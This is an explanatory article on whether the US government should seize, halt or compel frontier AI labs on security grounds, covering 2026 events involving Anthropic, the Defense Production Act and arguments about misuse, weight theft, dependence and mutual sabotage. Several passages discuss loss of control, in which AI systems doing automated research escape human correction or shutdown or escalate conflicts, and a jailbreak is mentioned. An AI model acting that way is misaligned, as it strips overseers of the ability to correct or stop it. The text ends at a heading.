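# National security as a reason for governments to seize or halt AI labs

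## What it means to seize, halt or leave alone an AI lab

A government can take over a company or order it to stop work on national security grounds. In 2026 the United States government invoked national security in three ways against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic is a frontier lab, a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models (others include OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI). In late February the Pentagon threatened to force the company to supply the armed forces on the government's terms. Days later it moved to bar the company's products from defence work. In June the Commerce Department issued an order that took Anthropic's two newest models offline.

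### What a lab holds

A lab's most valuable possession is its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Weights are stored as a file, and anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model without the lab's help. Unlike physical property, a government could seize the weights by copying them, leaving the company with everything it had before. Nobody could later be sure that every copy had been returned.

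Compute means the chips and data centres that train and run models. Labs rent much of it, so a government that wants to stop a lab can also go to the company that owns the machines. Amazon, for instance, is Anthropic's main cloud provider and one of its largest backers, according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* (2026). The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* suggests that control over releases may end up divided among labs, cloud providers and governments.

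The staff carry much of the knowledge needed for the next model, and they can resign. Some are foreign nationals, which mattered in June. Customers bring in the revenue, and many build the models into their own software. When the June order came, the law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised businesses to trace every sales platform and coding tool that might be calling the two models unnoticed.

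Training is the process that produces the weights: the lab runs very large amounts of data through its chips and adjusts the numbers until the model performs well. Internal use is what employees do with the model inside the company, such as writing code, running experiments and testing it. Release gives people outside the company access. Usually the lab keeps the weights on servers it controls and customers send requests over the internet, so the lab can switch a released model off within hours. (Some developers publish the weights instead, and nobody can recall those.)

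Release is also a matter of degree. On 9 June Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms: Claude Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for the general public, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small group of partners to use in defensive cybersecurity (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). A government can block the release of one form and allow the other. Blocking release does not remove every danger, since a thief can steal the weights of an unreleased model, and a model can misbehave inside the company that made it.

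### Two arguments from security

The familiar security argument is that the United States should not halt its AI labs, because advanced AI will matter greatly to military and economic power and rivals, above all China, would keep building it. A halt would therefore slow only the United States. This argument has already changed policy at least once. On 21 May 2026 President Trump was due to sign an executive order with a 90-day window for government review of new models. Buntz (2026) reports in *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* that he cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand, after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the venture capitalist David Sacks called him to argue that the window would slow American labs in their competition with China.

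The reverse argument starts from the same premise. If a model can affect the power of states that much, its theft, misuse or malfunction could do damage on a similar scale. On this view, a private company has neither the means nor the mandate to manage such a risk alone, so the government must take the decisions itself or stop the work until someone can do it safely. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the columnist Ackerman (2026) puts it bluntly, calling AI a weapon of mass destruction that does not belong in the hands of a few rich men. The Cairo Review argues that the labs' own conduct supports the premise, because a company that withholds a model from the public as too dangerous has conceded that some capabilities are too consequential for an ordinary product launch.

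But the premises may support taking over a lab's decisions without supporting a halt to its work, or the reverse, so whether they justify government action depends on which of the two the government has in mind.

### Six acts

Compelled supply is a government order that a company provide a product or service on the government's terms. The company keeps its property, managers and other customers but loses the right to refuse. The main American law for compelling supply is the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950, which lets the president direct private production for national defence. The Pentagon based its February threat on this law, according to a summary of *Fortune*'s coverage posted on the discussion site SoylentNews.

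A government that excludes a lab from its purchasing declines to buy the lab's products and can forbid its contractors to use them in their government work. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a finding that excludes a supplier from defence contracts on security grounds. An order to remove all Anthropic products from the department's systems within 180 days followed, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Anthropic could still train models and sell them to everybody else. Under the September ruling that upheld the designation, that includes the rest of the federal government, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

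A halt on release is a binding order to withhold a model from users or to withdraw it. The June order had this effect, although it only barred access by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available. Greenberg Traurig calls the order the first known American use of export-control powers to regulate a particular frontier model.

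A halt on training forbids a lab to start or continue making a new model, while its existing products can stay on sale. This is harder to police than an order to withdraw a model, because customers notice at once when a model disappears, but somebody such as an inspector or the cloud company has to check a data centre for a training run. None of the publicly known US orders against Anthropic in 2026 prohibited training.

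In temporary custody, the government takes possession of a lab's operations, premises or weights for a limited time, while the owners keep title. The officials in charge might run the lab, suspend its work, or only guard the weights.

Ownership means that the state holds title to the company or its main assets. Nationalization is the transfer of that title to the state, whether by agreed purchase or by force. "Seizure" refers only to forced nationalization and to custody imposed on an unwilling owner. A minority stake is different from nationalization. Kalash (2026) notes in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government 5 percent. A stake of that size would by itself leave the company's managers in charge, but Kalash counts equity stakes, subsidies and dependence on state contracts as the way nationalization begins. This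 is usually called soft nationalization, meaning growing state control of a lab that stays mainly privately owned.

| Act | Who keeps title | Who directs the work | Does the work stop? | How easily the government can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compelled supply | The company | The company, except for what the government orders | No; it may grow | Fairly easily, though the government may keep what it received |
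| Exclusion from government purchasing | The company | The company | Only the work for the excluding agencies | Easily on paper; slowly where contractors have switched to other models |
| Halt on release | The company | The company | Outside use stops; training and internal use can continue | Easily, if the lab still runs the model on its own servers |
| Halt on training | The company | The company, within the ban | New models stop; existing ones can stay on sale | Easily on paper; the lost time does not come back |
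| Temporary custody | The company | Officials or managers they appoint | Only if the officials choose | With difficulty: property can go back, but staff may have left and copies of the weights may remain |
| Ownership | The state | The state, or managers it appoints | Only if the state chooses | With most difficulty: the state has to find a buyer and agree terms |

Most of the last column is inferred from how labs work, because there is little experience to draw on. The halt on release is the only one of the six that the government has both imposed on a frontier lab and fully withdrawn. The government withdrew it after 18 days, and access to Fable 5 returned the next day.

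### Control without a stop, and a stop without control

The clearest example of a seizure meant to keep work going is President Truman's order of April 1952, during the Korean War. He told his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills because a strike was about to shut them. The Supreme Court ruled against him that June. The order of 12 June 2026 was the reverse, a halt without a seizure. Two Anthropic models became unavailable to every customer in the world, but the Commerce Department acquired no shares in the company, no weights and no seat on its board.

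The Cairo Review places formal seizure at the outer edge of a continuum of state controls. That is a reasonable way to measure how much say the state has, but a poor guide to what happens to the technology. A lab in state hands might train faster than before, with first call on chips and electricity, while a wholly private lab under a halt order might not train at all. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has said it might be better if building artificial general intelligence "were a government project". That remark is about who should do the building, not about pausing it, and anyone who wants the work to stop needs a separate argument for stopping.

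A government can also choose forbearance, which means leaving a lab alone by not using a power to intervene that it has or could obtain. The executive order that Trump did sign, on 2 June, is an example. Buntz describes it as a request that developers voluntarily submit their most powerful models for review up to 30 days before release. Robles's *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (2026) reports that in September the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Some people defend forbearance on principle. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats the present calls for state control as a repeat of those made during every earlier technological revolution.

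Forbearance is not always easy to distinguish from intervention. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that in late June OpenAI gave its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small set of approved customers after the government asked it to. Strictly, the government was forbearing, since it only made a request. But Fable 5 was offline by order that same week, and OpenAI may well have considered that when deciding how to respond.

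### The main events of 2026

- 24 February: Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sets Anthropic a deadline to drop its limits on military use of Claude, by eWeek's chronology. The threat to use the DPA dates from the same week.
- 27 February: After Anthropic refuses, Trump orders federal agencies to stop using its software, and Hegseth declares the company a supply-chain risk.
- 3 March: Hegseth issues a formal determination against Anthropic under a procurement-security law of 2018. Anthropic sues on 9 March.
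- 26 March: A federal judge in California, Rita Lin, temporarily blocks the government's ban.
- 8 April: The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., declines to suspend the Pentagon's exclusion. eWeek presents this as a reversal of Judge Lin, but the words it quotes from the ruling are a refusal to grant a stay.
- 21 May: Trump cancels the signing of the order with the 90-day review window.
- 2 June: Trump signs the version with voluntary review. On 5 June he signs a second directive, on military and intelligence use of AI, and says his team will "look into" a public ownership stake in AI companies.
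- 9 June: Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
- 12 June: The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models after a report of a jailbreak (a way of getting a model to bypass its safeguards). A senior official blames the company's "recklessness" in responding, in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The company, in Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), calls the jailbreak narrow and says that the government's letter gave no specifics.
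- 26 June: The government lets Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US companies and federal agencies, more than 100 of them by the count of Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.
- 30 June: The government lifts the export controls. Fable 5 returns worldwide on 1 July.
- 27 August: The California court sets aside a parallel supply-chain-risk designation, which the Pentagon had made under a different statute.
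- 25 September: The appeals court in Washington upholds the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one. Anthropic has since challenged that ruling, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), published on 13 November.
- 29 September: Trump and the leaders of six technology companies sign a voluntary accord on controls and audits for frontier models. An executive order of the same day tells agencies to say "super intelligence" for AI and imposes no duties on private parties, as Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains.
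- 4 October: Trump names Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", a task force on AI, as reported in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force' on AI* (2026).
- 3 December: Members of the administration's AI task force meet the signatories. The companies agree to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

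## The security arguments for taking control or stopping work

A government that invokes national security against an AI lab may be worried about any of four dangers. Outsiders might misuse the lab's model, a rival state might steal the weights, the lab might lose control of its own system, or the armed forces might come to depend on a supplier that can refuse them. Officials and commentators often mention several of these dangers together, but each supports a different action, and an action that reduces one danger can leave another unchanged or make it worse.

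### Four dangers and what would reduce them

The June order against Fable 5 followed a report of a jailbreak, so the concern was misuse by outsiders. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, argues that this danger is serious because attackers have the advantage over defenders in both biology and infrastructure. Developing a treatment for an engineered pathogen takes far longer than releasing the pathogen. Operators of power grids and water plants can leave software flaws unrepaired for years, partly because their systems have to keep running. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with limited expertise, killed 13 people with sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, and a capable model might supply the expertise such a group lacks.

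If the worry is misuse, the government should halt release, since a terrorist gets no help from a model he cannot access. It would not need to stop the lab from training models or take ownership of the lab. Even a full halt on release may be more than the danger requires. Hendrycks and colleagues would let a virologist with a verified identity use capabilities that an anonymous customer could not.

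Halting releases does little to prevent theft, because unreleased models can be stolen too. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made theft central to *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. He wrote that, on the labs' course at the time, China could take both the research breakthroughs and the weights. His remedy amounts to custody by the state, which would vet researchers, monitor them constantly, have them work in rooms built for classified material and guard the data centres. Training would continue quickly, because he also wants the United States to win. Halting training would leave fewer new models to steal, but it would also give up the lead that he wants secrecy to protect.

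Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or shut down an AI system that acts against their wishes. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about fully automated AI research, in which AI systems design their successors without people. They imagine 10,000 copies of one system, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would fit into a year, and they think people would then probably lose control with existing safeguards.

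*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that deterrence may fail against an uncontrolled AI, because deterrence requires an adversary who perceives threats and weighs costs. Changing the lab's owner does not solve the problem either. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the same failures become more dangerous in military hands, where a system might escalate a conflict faster than people can follow. The direct remedy is to halt training, perhaps with limits on how the lab uses its newest model internally. Halting only the release of models would not address the danger, since automated research happens inside the company. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article.

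Dependence poses a different danger, that the state will have too little control over the model. The Cairo Review predicts that once frontier models become central to cyber operations, targeting or logistics, the government will demand assured access and a right to override the developer. Anthropic had already put Claude into classified systems while refusing two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The military argues that a supplier should not be able to veto lawful uses that the government considers necessary. This argument supports compelling the developer to supply the model or finding a second supplier, but not halting work.

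People reason badly when they run these arguments together. Someone might argue that the government should take over a company because its model could help terrorists make a pathogen, China could steal it, and the Pentagon cannot do without it. All three claims may be true, but the pathogen risk is a reason to let fewer people use the model, while the Pentagon's need is a reason to put it to more uses. A takeover meant to guarantee military supply might also speed up training, which would increase the danger of losing control of the AI. The pandemic risk makes the argument seem serious, but the takeover it proposes is a response to a procurement dispute. Opponents of intervention sometimes make the same error, showing that public ownership would be a mistake and concluding that the government should not halt anything either.

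### The argument in general form

Most of the writing in favour of intervention relies on some version of the following argument:

1. Frontier AI gives its holder, or soon will give its holder, a capability comparable to a strategic weapon.
2. A private company cannot secure that capability against theft or contain it if something goes wrong.
3. The state can do better.
4. Milder measures would fail.
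5. Therefore the state should take control of the leading labs or stop their work.

Aschenbrenner comes nearest to holding all of it, though even he doubts that the government would be competent. Someone who wants only a halt can manage with a weaker version of premise 3, since officials would not have to run a lab well, only to recognise when one should stop. (Whether a government in control would in fact be more careful is a large question of its own, as is whether the gains would justify the costs.)

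#### Is it comparable to a strategic weapon?

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of military advantage. With the smaller, a state could subdue its enemies while leaving nuclear deterrence intact, for instance with a cyberweapon that destroys a country's infrastructure all at once. With the larger, it could eliminate that deterrence, for instance by locating every missile submarine and mobile launcher. Their best point is that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, would let a state invent weapons faster than anyone else, so its importance doesn't depend on any one of these examples. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would make the whole American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s.

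The evidence from 2026 is more modest, though not trivial. The Cairo Review cites reports from early June that the National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for vulnerabilities in Chinese networks. Ya Libnan reports that on 30 November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind encryption standards meant to last for decades. Experts said the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but cryptographers were worried enough to form an emergency review group.

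Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, objects to comparing AI to nuclear weapons. He argues that his chips run video games, medical imaging and logistics, and that he recommends them to his family, as nobody would an atomic bomb. The Cairo Review adds that the comparison can be self-fulfilling. If American executives keep likening their products to nuclear weapons, Beijing will treat the labs as a weapons programme, and both governments will bring their labs under closer state control.

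Huang sells chips, which does not make his objection wrong, but the objection applies only to chips. A chip's harmless uses show little about a particular set of weights that can find unknown flaws in a rival's networks. Aschenbrenner replies that nuclear technology had civilian uses too, and that the state kept the bombs while private companies built power stations. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a more exact test based on three capabilities (sophisticated cyberattack, expert virology and fully autonomous AI research), regardless of whether a system counts as artificial general intelligence. This test makes the premise defensible but narrows it. If only some capabilities are like weapons, the premise supports state control over only those capabilities, which excludes most of what a lab sells.

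#### Is a private company unable to secure or contain it?

Aschenbrenner argues that to prevent theft by Chinese intelligence at full effort, a company would need to severely restrict its staff, including their freedom to leave, and physically protect its data centres. He thinks a company probably could not do this without the intelligence agencies. His argument about containment is that a lab that wants to use part of its lead for safety work cannot count on its competitors to do the same.

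The labs have since conceded much of the second point. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei wrote that only law could ensure everyone complied, and suggested that the government have authority to block training or releases. On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for shared limits on how far superintelligence should be allowed to surpass people. Ya Libnan relays a report that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released.

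The value of these concessions is disputed. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large labs can absorb the fixed costs of such rules and small ones cannot. From the other political side, Ackerman reports a widespread suspicion that the companies use apocalyptic forecasts to advertise the power of their products before selling shares to the public. Both could be right about motives. But by Amodei's account, Anthropic has also delayed the start of training its next model by six weeks and pushed back its release schedule, and a company that only wanted publicity could have got it with less sacrifice.

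A stronger objection concerns theft. Hendrycks and colleagues think it is implausible that anybody could achieve security good enough to stop a superpower. It would take years of extreme effort. Chinese nationals also make up a double-digit percentage of the researchers at most American AI companies, and the United States would lose them to competitors if it removed them. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend aiming lower, at defences that would stop well-funded terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders. On this view, companies could not build these defences alone, but they could do so while staying private if the government shared intelligence, allowed thorough background checks and required tests of each lab's defences.

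Aschenbrenner can answer that a company is private mainly in name if the state vets its staff and guards its buildings. That fairly describes where his own proposal leads, but it is less fair to Hendrycks and colleagues, who ask for much less. The part of the premise about theft therefore supports government help, and it supports custody only for someone who insists on defeating a superpower. The part about containment supports a rule that binds all the labs at once, because seizing one lab would leave its competitors racing.

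#### Would milder measures fail?

The best defence of this premise is speed. Aschenbrenner imagines a year in which AI systems do most AI research and the situation changes every week. Officials would have to decide, on ambiguous evidence, whether to delay the next training run while intelligence reports suggested that China had stolen the weights. Safety standards that take years to write would be useless then, and he compares the task to fighting a war.

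Rules also need thresholds that are hard to define well, and more time would not solve this. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which researchers disagreed about red lines, meaning thresholds that would trigger a large response from developers or governments. Even supporters saw that defining a threshold more precisely, for example as a score on a particular test, moves it further from the risk it should track. A vague threshold such as "autonomous self-improvement" avoids this, but nobody knows how to measure it.

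The obvious objection is that hardly anyone has tried the milder measures, so they have not yet failed. Ya Libnan reported no new laws and no real enforcement in early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first public call for oversight. Adam Thierer, in an R Street Institute essay, prefers broad-based taxes and generally applicable regulation to state control. Hendrycks and colleagues want mandatory government testing and a presumption that developers are partly liable for catastrophic misuse. They place nationalization at the "high control" end of a scale and recommend the middle throughout.

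Defenders reply that governments cannot always wait for a failure before acting. If somebody publishes the weights of a model that can design pathogens, no later law can retrieve them, and a lab that loses control of a superintelligence may not get a second chance. This is their strongest reply, and it favours a halt more than a seizure, because officials who acted on weak evidence can reverse a halt more easily. But the problem with thresholds remains, because governments still have to know when to order a halt and when to lift it.

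### Who holds these views

Aschenbrenner's main claim was that by 2027 or 2028 the United States would have some form of government project to build artificial general intelligence. He described this as a forecast, not a recommendation. He expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, after the first frightening demonstrations of what AI could do. The leading labs would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He expected the government's relationship with the labs to resemble the Pentagon's relationship with contractors such as Boeing and Lockheed Martin, rather than literal nationalization.

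At the end of 2026, Aschenbrenner's forecast of the mood looks accurate. Mythos was the sort of demonstration he had in mind, and the Pentagon and the Commerce Department both moved against Anthropic within months. His forecast of the response has been less accurate so far. Congress has not appropriated trillions of dollars, and the labs have not merged. The Cairo Review judged in June that the country was not close to formal nationalization, though it thought soft nationalization had begun. Aschenbrenner also expected smooth cooperation, but the Pentagon and Anthropic quarreled openly. His dates run to 2028, so none of this refutes him yet.

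Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes Aschenbrenner as predicting that key breakthroughs would leak to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026. It is hard to check whether they did, because successful espionage stays secret. Chinese developers are close behind the leading American labs, but that might be due to theft, published research or their own good work.

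Ackerman's demands go further than Aschenbrenner's, but his argument relies less on AI being a weapon than his talk of mass destruction suggests. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he writes that the government can use the Defense Production Act to take the companies and should pay their owners nothing. He also says that outsiders cannot tell whether the labs are building an extinction machine or committing fraud, and if it is fraud, there is no weapon to confiscate.

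In *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, published in his newsletter Forever Wars in November 2025, Ackerman argues that if AI is as vital to national security as its owners say when they want public money, then it is too important to leave in their hands. This is a good argument against an executive who makes the claim and resists the consequence, but it does not show anybody else that the claim is true. Ackerman's own reason for confiscation is that a few very rich men should not hold so much power in a democracy. He asks socialists to redefine national security as the defence of democracy, but he offers no argument about theft or misuse.

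He also attacks a draft bill that Anthropic supports. He says it would let regulators block the release of a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion of damage, and he takes this to mean that the bill permits any lesser harm. That doesn't follow, because a threshold for blocking a release doesn't permit the harms below it. But his description shows that Anthropic, which disputed the government's halt on its own product in June, accepts that the government should have some power to halt a release.

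Alex Karp, the chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, predicts nationalization and warns against it. In early 2026 he said that if Silicon Valley threatened everyone's office jobs and also refused to work with the military, the government would nationalize its technology, as Futurism reports. His point about refusing military work describes the danger of dependence from a supplier's side. By June he was saying that he had been telling other executives for six months that nationalization was coming, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*. He advised them to stop boasting about layoffs.

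Altman's position is less clear. After remarking that a government project might be better, he said that it did not seem very likely on the current trajectory. Lichtenberg reports that Altman had also been privately pitching officials on a government ownership stake and had proposed a public wealth fund in April. Such a stake would share out profits but would not secure model weights or stop a training run.

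Sacks accepts much of the weapon premise but rejects the conclusion. According to Forever Wars, he said in 2025 that losing the AI race would alter the world's balance of power very unfavourably. Yet in June 2026 he opposed nationalization, arguing that it would speed up a fusion of corporate and government power and might leave the United States with social controls like China's. He denies that the state would be a safer holder of AI, whatever its capabilities.

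Thierer mainly argues that outright ownership and equity stakes rest on the same mistaken premise, that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets. He adds that either one would require officials to decide which firms deserve support and which technical approaches to develop. This is a serious objection to a permanent takeover, but it has less force against a halt on one release, because an official can order that without choosing anyone's research programme.

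*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) is the most detailed recent plan for nationalizing the labs, but it makes no security argument. Schneier and Sanders (the data scientist Nathan Sanders, not the senator) argue that the companies may never earn a lasting profit, because models are expensive to train and lose their value within months, and competitors give similar ones away. If investors give up on the companies, the government should take them over. The research side would become something like a national laboratory, overseen by Congress, and the data centres would operate like water or electricity utilities. The public would get open models that are accountable to voters, and investors would get no generous payout.

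Schneier and Sanders treat artificial general intelligence as a story for investors, and they describe the leading models as near-commodities that Chinese developers match within months. These premises count against the security case, because there would be little point in guarding models that are so easily matched. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill of June 2026, which would take half the stock of the largest AI firms for a public fund, likewise aims to share the gains from AI. Support for public ownership on such grounds does not imply agreement that security requires it.

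### Whether the threat of sabotage is a reason to stop

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that if a lab in one country were about to build superintelligence, rival states would have a reason to stop the project before it was finished. If the lab kept control of the system, its government could dominate every rival. If it lost control, the rivals would suffer along with everyone else.

Hendrycks and colleagues also think rivals would have the means to sabotage a project. Spies could learn what to target, and insiders or hackers could then covertly spoil a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. If that failed, a rival could openly attack the cooling or power supply, then strike the data centre with missiles, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Building a data centre underground would take three to five times as long and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and insiders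 could still betray it. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

They use this argument against a government takeover. Satellites could see a national project in a desert compound, and the project would signal a bid for dominance, so China would have every reason to disable it. They do not conclude that Washington should stop its own labs, and they write that their measures stabilise progress without halting it. But their premises can also support a case for stopping. If a rival will attack a lab that nears dominance, and the government cannot protect the lab, then letting the lab get that far exposes the country to an attack and possibly war. The government could remove the rival's motive for attacking by forbidding the step it fears.

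On their account that step is fully automated AI research, so the halt would be narrow, and ordinary products could stay on sale. The halt would also have to be visible, because a rival that didn't know about it would go on planning its attack. This conflicts with the argument from theft, which calls for secretly moving the researchers to a guarded site. To the Chinese government, a lab that disappeared into a secure compound would look like the project it needed to sabotage.

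The usual objection to a halt is that it would let China overtake the United States. If MAIM is right, the United States could sabotage a Chinese project just as China could sabotage an American one, so neither could gain much from the other's restraint. If sabotage would not work, the objection stands, but then the lab is in no danger of sabotage, and that danger is no longer a reason to stop it.

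Much therefore depends on whether sabotage would work, and there are good reasons to doubt it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) suggests that such deterrence may be temporary, because AI might improve the defences of large, state-backed projects until cyberattacks and covert sabotage no longer succeeded. The standoff would then depend on threats of missile attack alone, which would be dangerously unstable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites several other critics, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who wrote that mutual sabotage of AI probably will not work. The historical precedent that Hendrycks and colleagues mention is also ambiguous, since the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not do it.

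*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) attacks the comparison with nuclear deterrence by means of a simple model. A state considering a nuclear first strike wins a prize worth V if it destroys the enemy's arsenal, which happens with probability π. If the strike fails, retaliation costs it D. The attempt itself costs I. Striking is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

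If I = 1 and D = 100, the prize must be worth more than 102 when the strike has an even chance of success, and more than 910 when the chance is one in ten. Waiting becomes safer for both sides as retaliation becomes more certain and more severe.

The paper argues that a race to build artificial general intelligence has no equivalent of retaliation. If a state finishes first and controls its system, it dominates its rival too completely for the rival to hit back. If the system escapes control, the state that waited suffers as well. Waiting therefore does not keep a state safe, and both sides keep racing. A defender of MAIM can answer that it relies on the threat of sabotage before a state finishes, not on retaliation afterwards. But the rival would then have to notice the decisive step in time, which may be hard because that step is software running inside a data centre.

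The sabotage argument therefore gives a government a reason to stop part of its own lab's work if a rival could see the decisive step coming, could and would use force to prevent it, and could tell that the lab had stopped. In that case, the argument supports limiting automated AI research in a way other states can verify. It gives no reason to stop ordinary products, and it counts against putting the lab under military guard.

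## Forcing a lab to supply: the Defense Production Act and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic arose from one of the four dangers, dependence on a supplier that can refuse. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, but he instead excluded the company from defence work, so the courts have ruled only on the exclusion.

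### What the Act allows

Congress passed the Act during the Korean War to get industry to produce what the armed forces needed. Of the three parts, or titles, in use today, Title I contains the power to compel. The president can require a company to perform a defence contract before its other work, which for Anthropic would mean answering the Pentagon's requests to Claude ahead of everyone else's. He can also require any company he finds capable to accept a contract, and he can "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires.

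*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the government routinely issues priority orders, including for software. It has used the wider powers much less. During the Korean War it rationed aluminium and copper between military and civilian producers, and during the coronavirus pandemic the Trump and Biden administrations redirected vaccines and medical supplies. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's appeals court, who found that the government had barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. Baker suspects that executive-branch lawyers slip wording this broad into bills when nobody is paying attention.

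The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) interprets Title I as requiring the president to find, before using it, that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its defence needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. Calling Claude scarce is odd because Anthropic can serve more customers by adding computers, though the computers themselves are scarce. Federal regulations also let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not accept its regular terms of sale, but the Commerce Department can override both exceptions.

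Title III lets the president make or guarantee loans, commit to purchases and pay subsidies to expand production that the country's defence needs. In July 2025 the Pentagon used this title to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, a rare-earths mining company, in a deal that put the Pentagon on course to become the company's largest shareholder. The Act does not explicitly authorise equity investments, but if the practice survives, the government might try to buy a stake in an AI lab the same way, which would be a form of soft nationalization. None of the three titles, as the Congressional Research Service describes them, lets the president take a company from its owners, so Ackerman's plan to confiscate the labs under the Act would need some other legal basis.

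Title VII lets the president demand any information he considers necessary to administer the Act. The fine for refusing is at most $10,000, which is trivial for a frontier lab, although Rozenshtein points out that defying an order to supply can bring criminal penalties. Title VII also lets companies make voluntary agreements with the government and with one another. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reports that Trump used this provision in June 2026 to bring munitions makers together, after the war with Iran raised concern about stockpiles. AI labs could perhaps coordinate their security this way, but an agreement would bind only the labs that chose to join.

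Section 707 of the Act protects companies from liability for damages for anything they do, or fail to do, because they are complying with an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. A cloud provider that broke its contract with a lab because the government had ordered it to redirect its machines could use this as a defence if the lab sued.

President Biden's 2023 executive order had already applied the Act to AI labs, using Title VII to make developers report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights. Republicans called this overreach, and Trump rescinded the order after he returned to office. The precedent makes it harder for a lab to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all. But a duty to report is much milder than a duty to supply, and Rozenshtein calls the step between them an enormous escalation.

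### How long the powers last

Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, which it has done at least 53 times since 1950. The 2014 renewal lasted five years and the 2019 renewal lasted six, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*. The powers lapsed in October and November 2025, and Congress then revived them with a new expiry date of 30 September 2026.

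Trump signed a stopgap funding law on 2 September, according to National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) dates the signing to 3 September and lists defence production among the authorities the law extended. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moves the Defense Production Act's expiry to 11 December and changes nothing else in the Act. So the powers are in force in early December 2026 on their old terms, and most of them lapse after 11 December unless Congress acts again.

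In April a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a longer renewal, which would extend the Act to 2031 and let the president use Title I only to address a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. Hegseth's threat would have been harder to carry out under that bill because he would have needed a declared emergency, although presidents declare national emergencies themselves. As of August the Senate had no matching bill. The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) expected Congress to handle its expiring laws through a large year-end package, another short extension, or a mix of the two.

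### From a contract to an ultimatum

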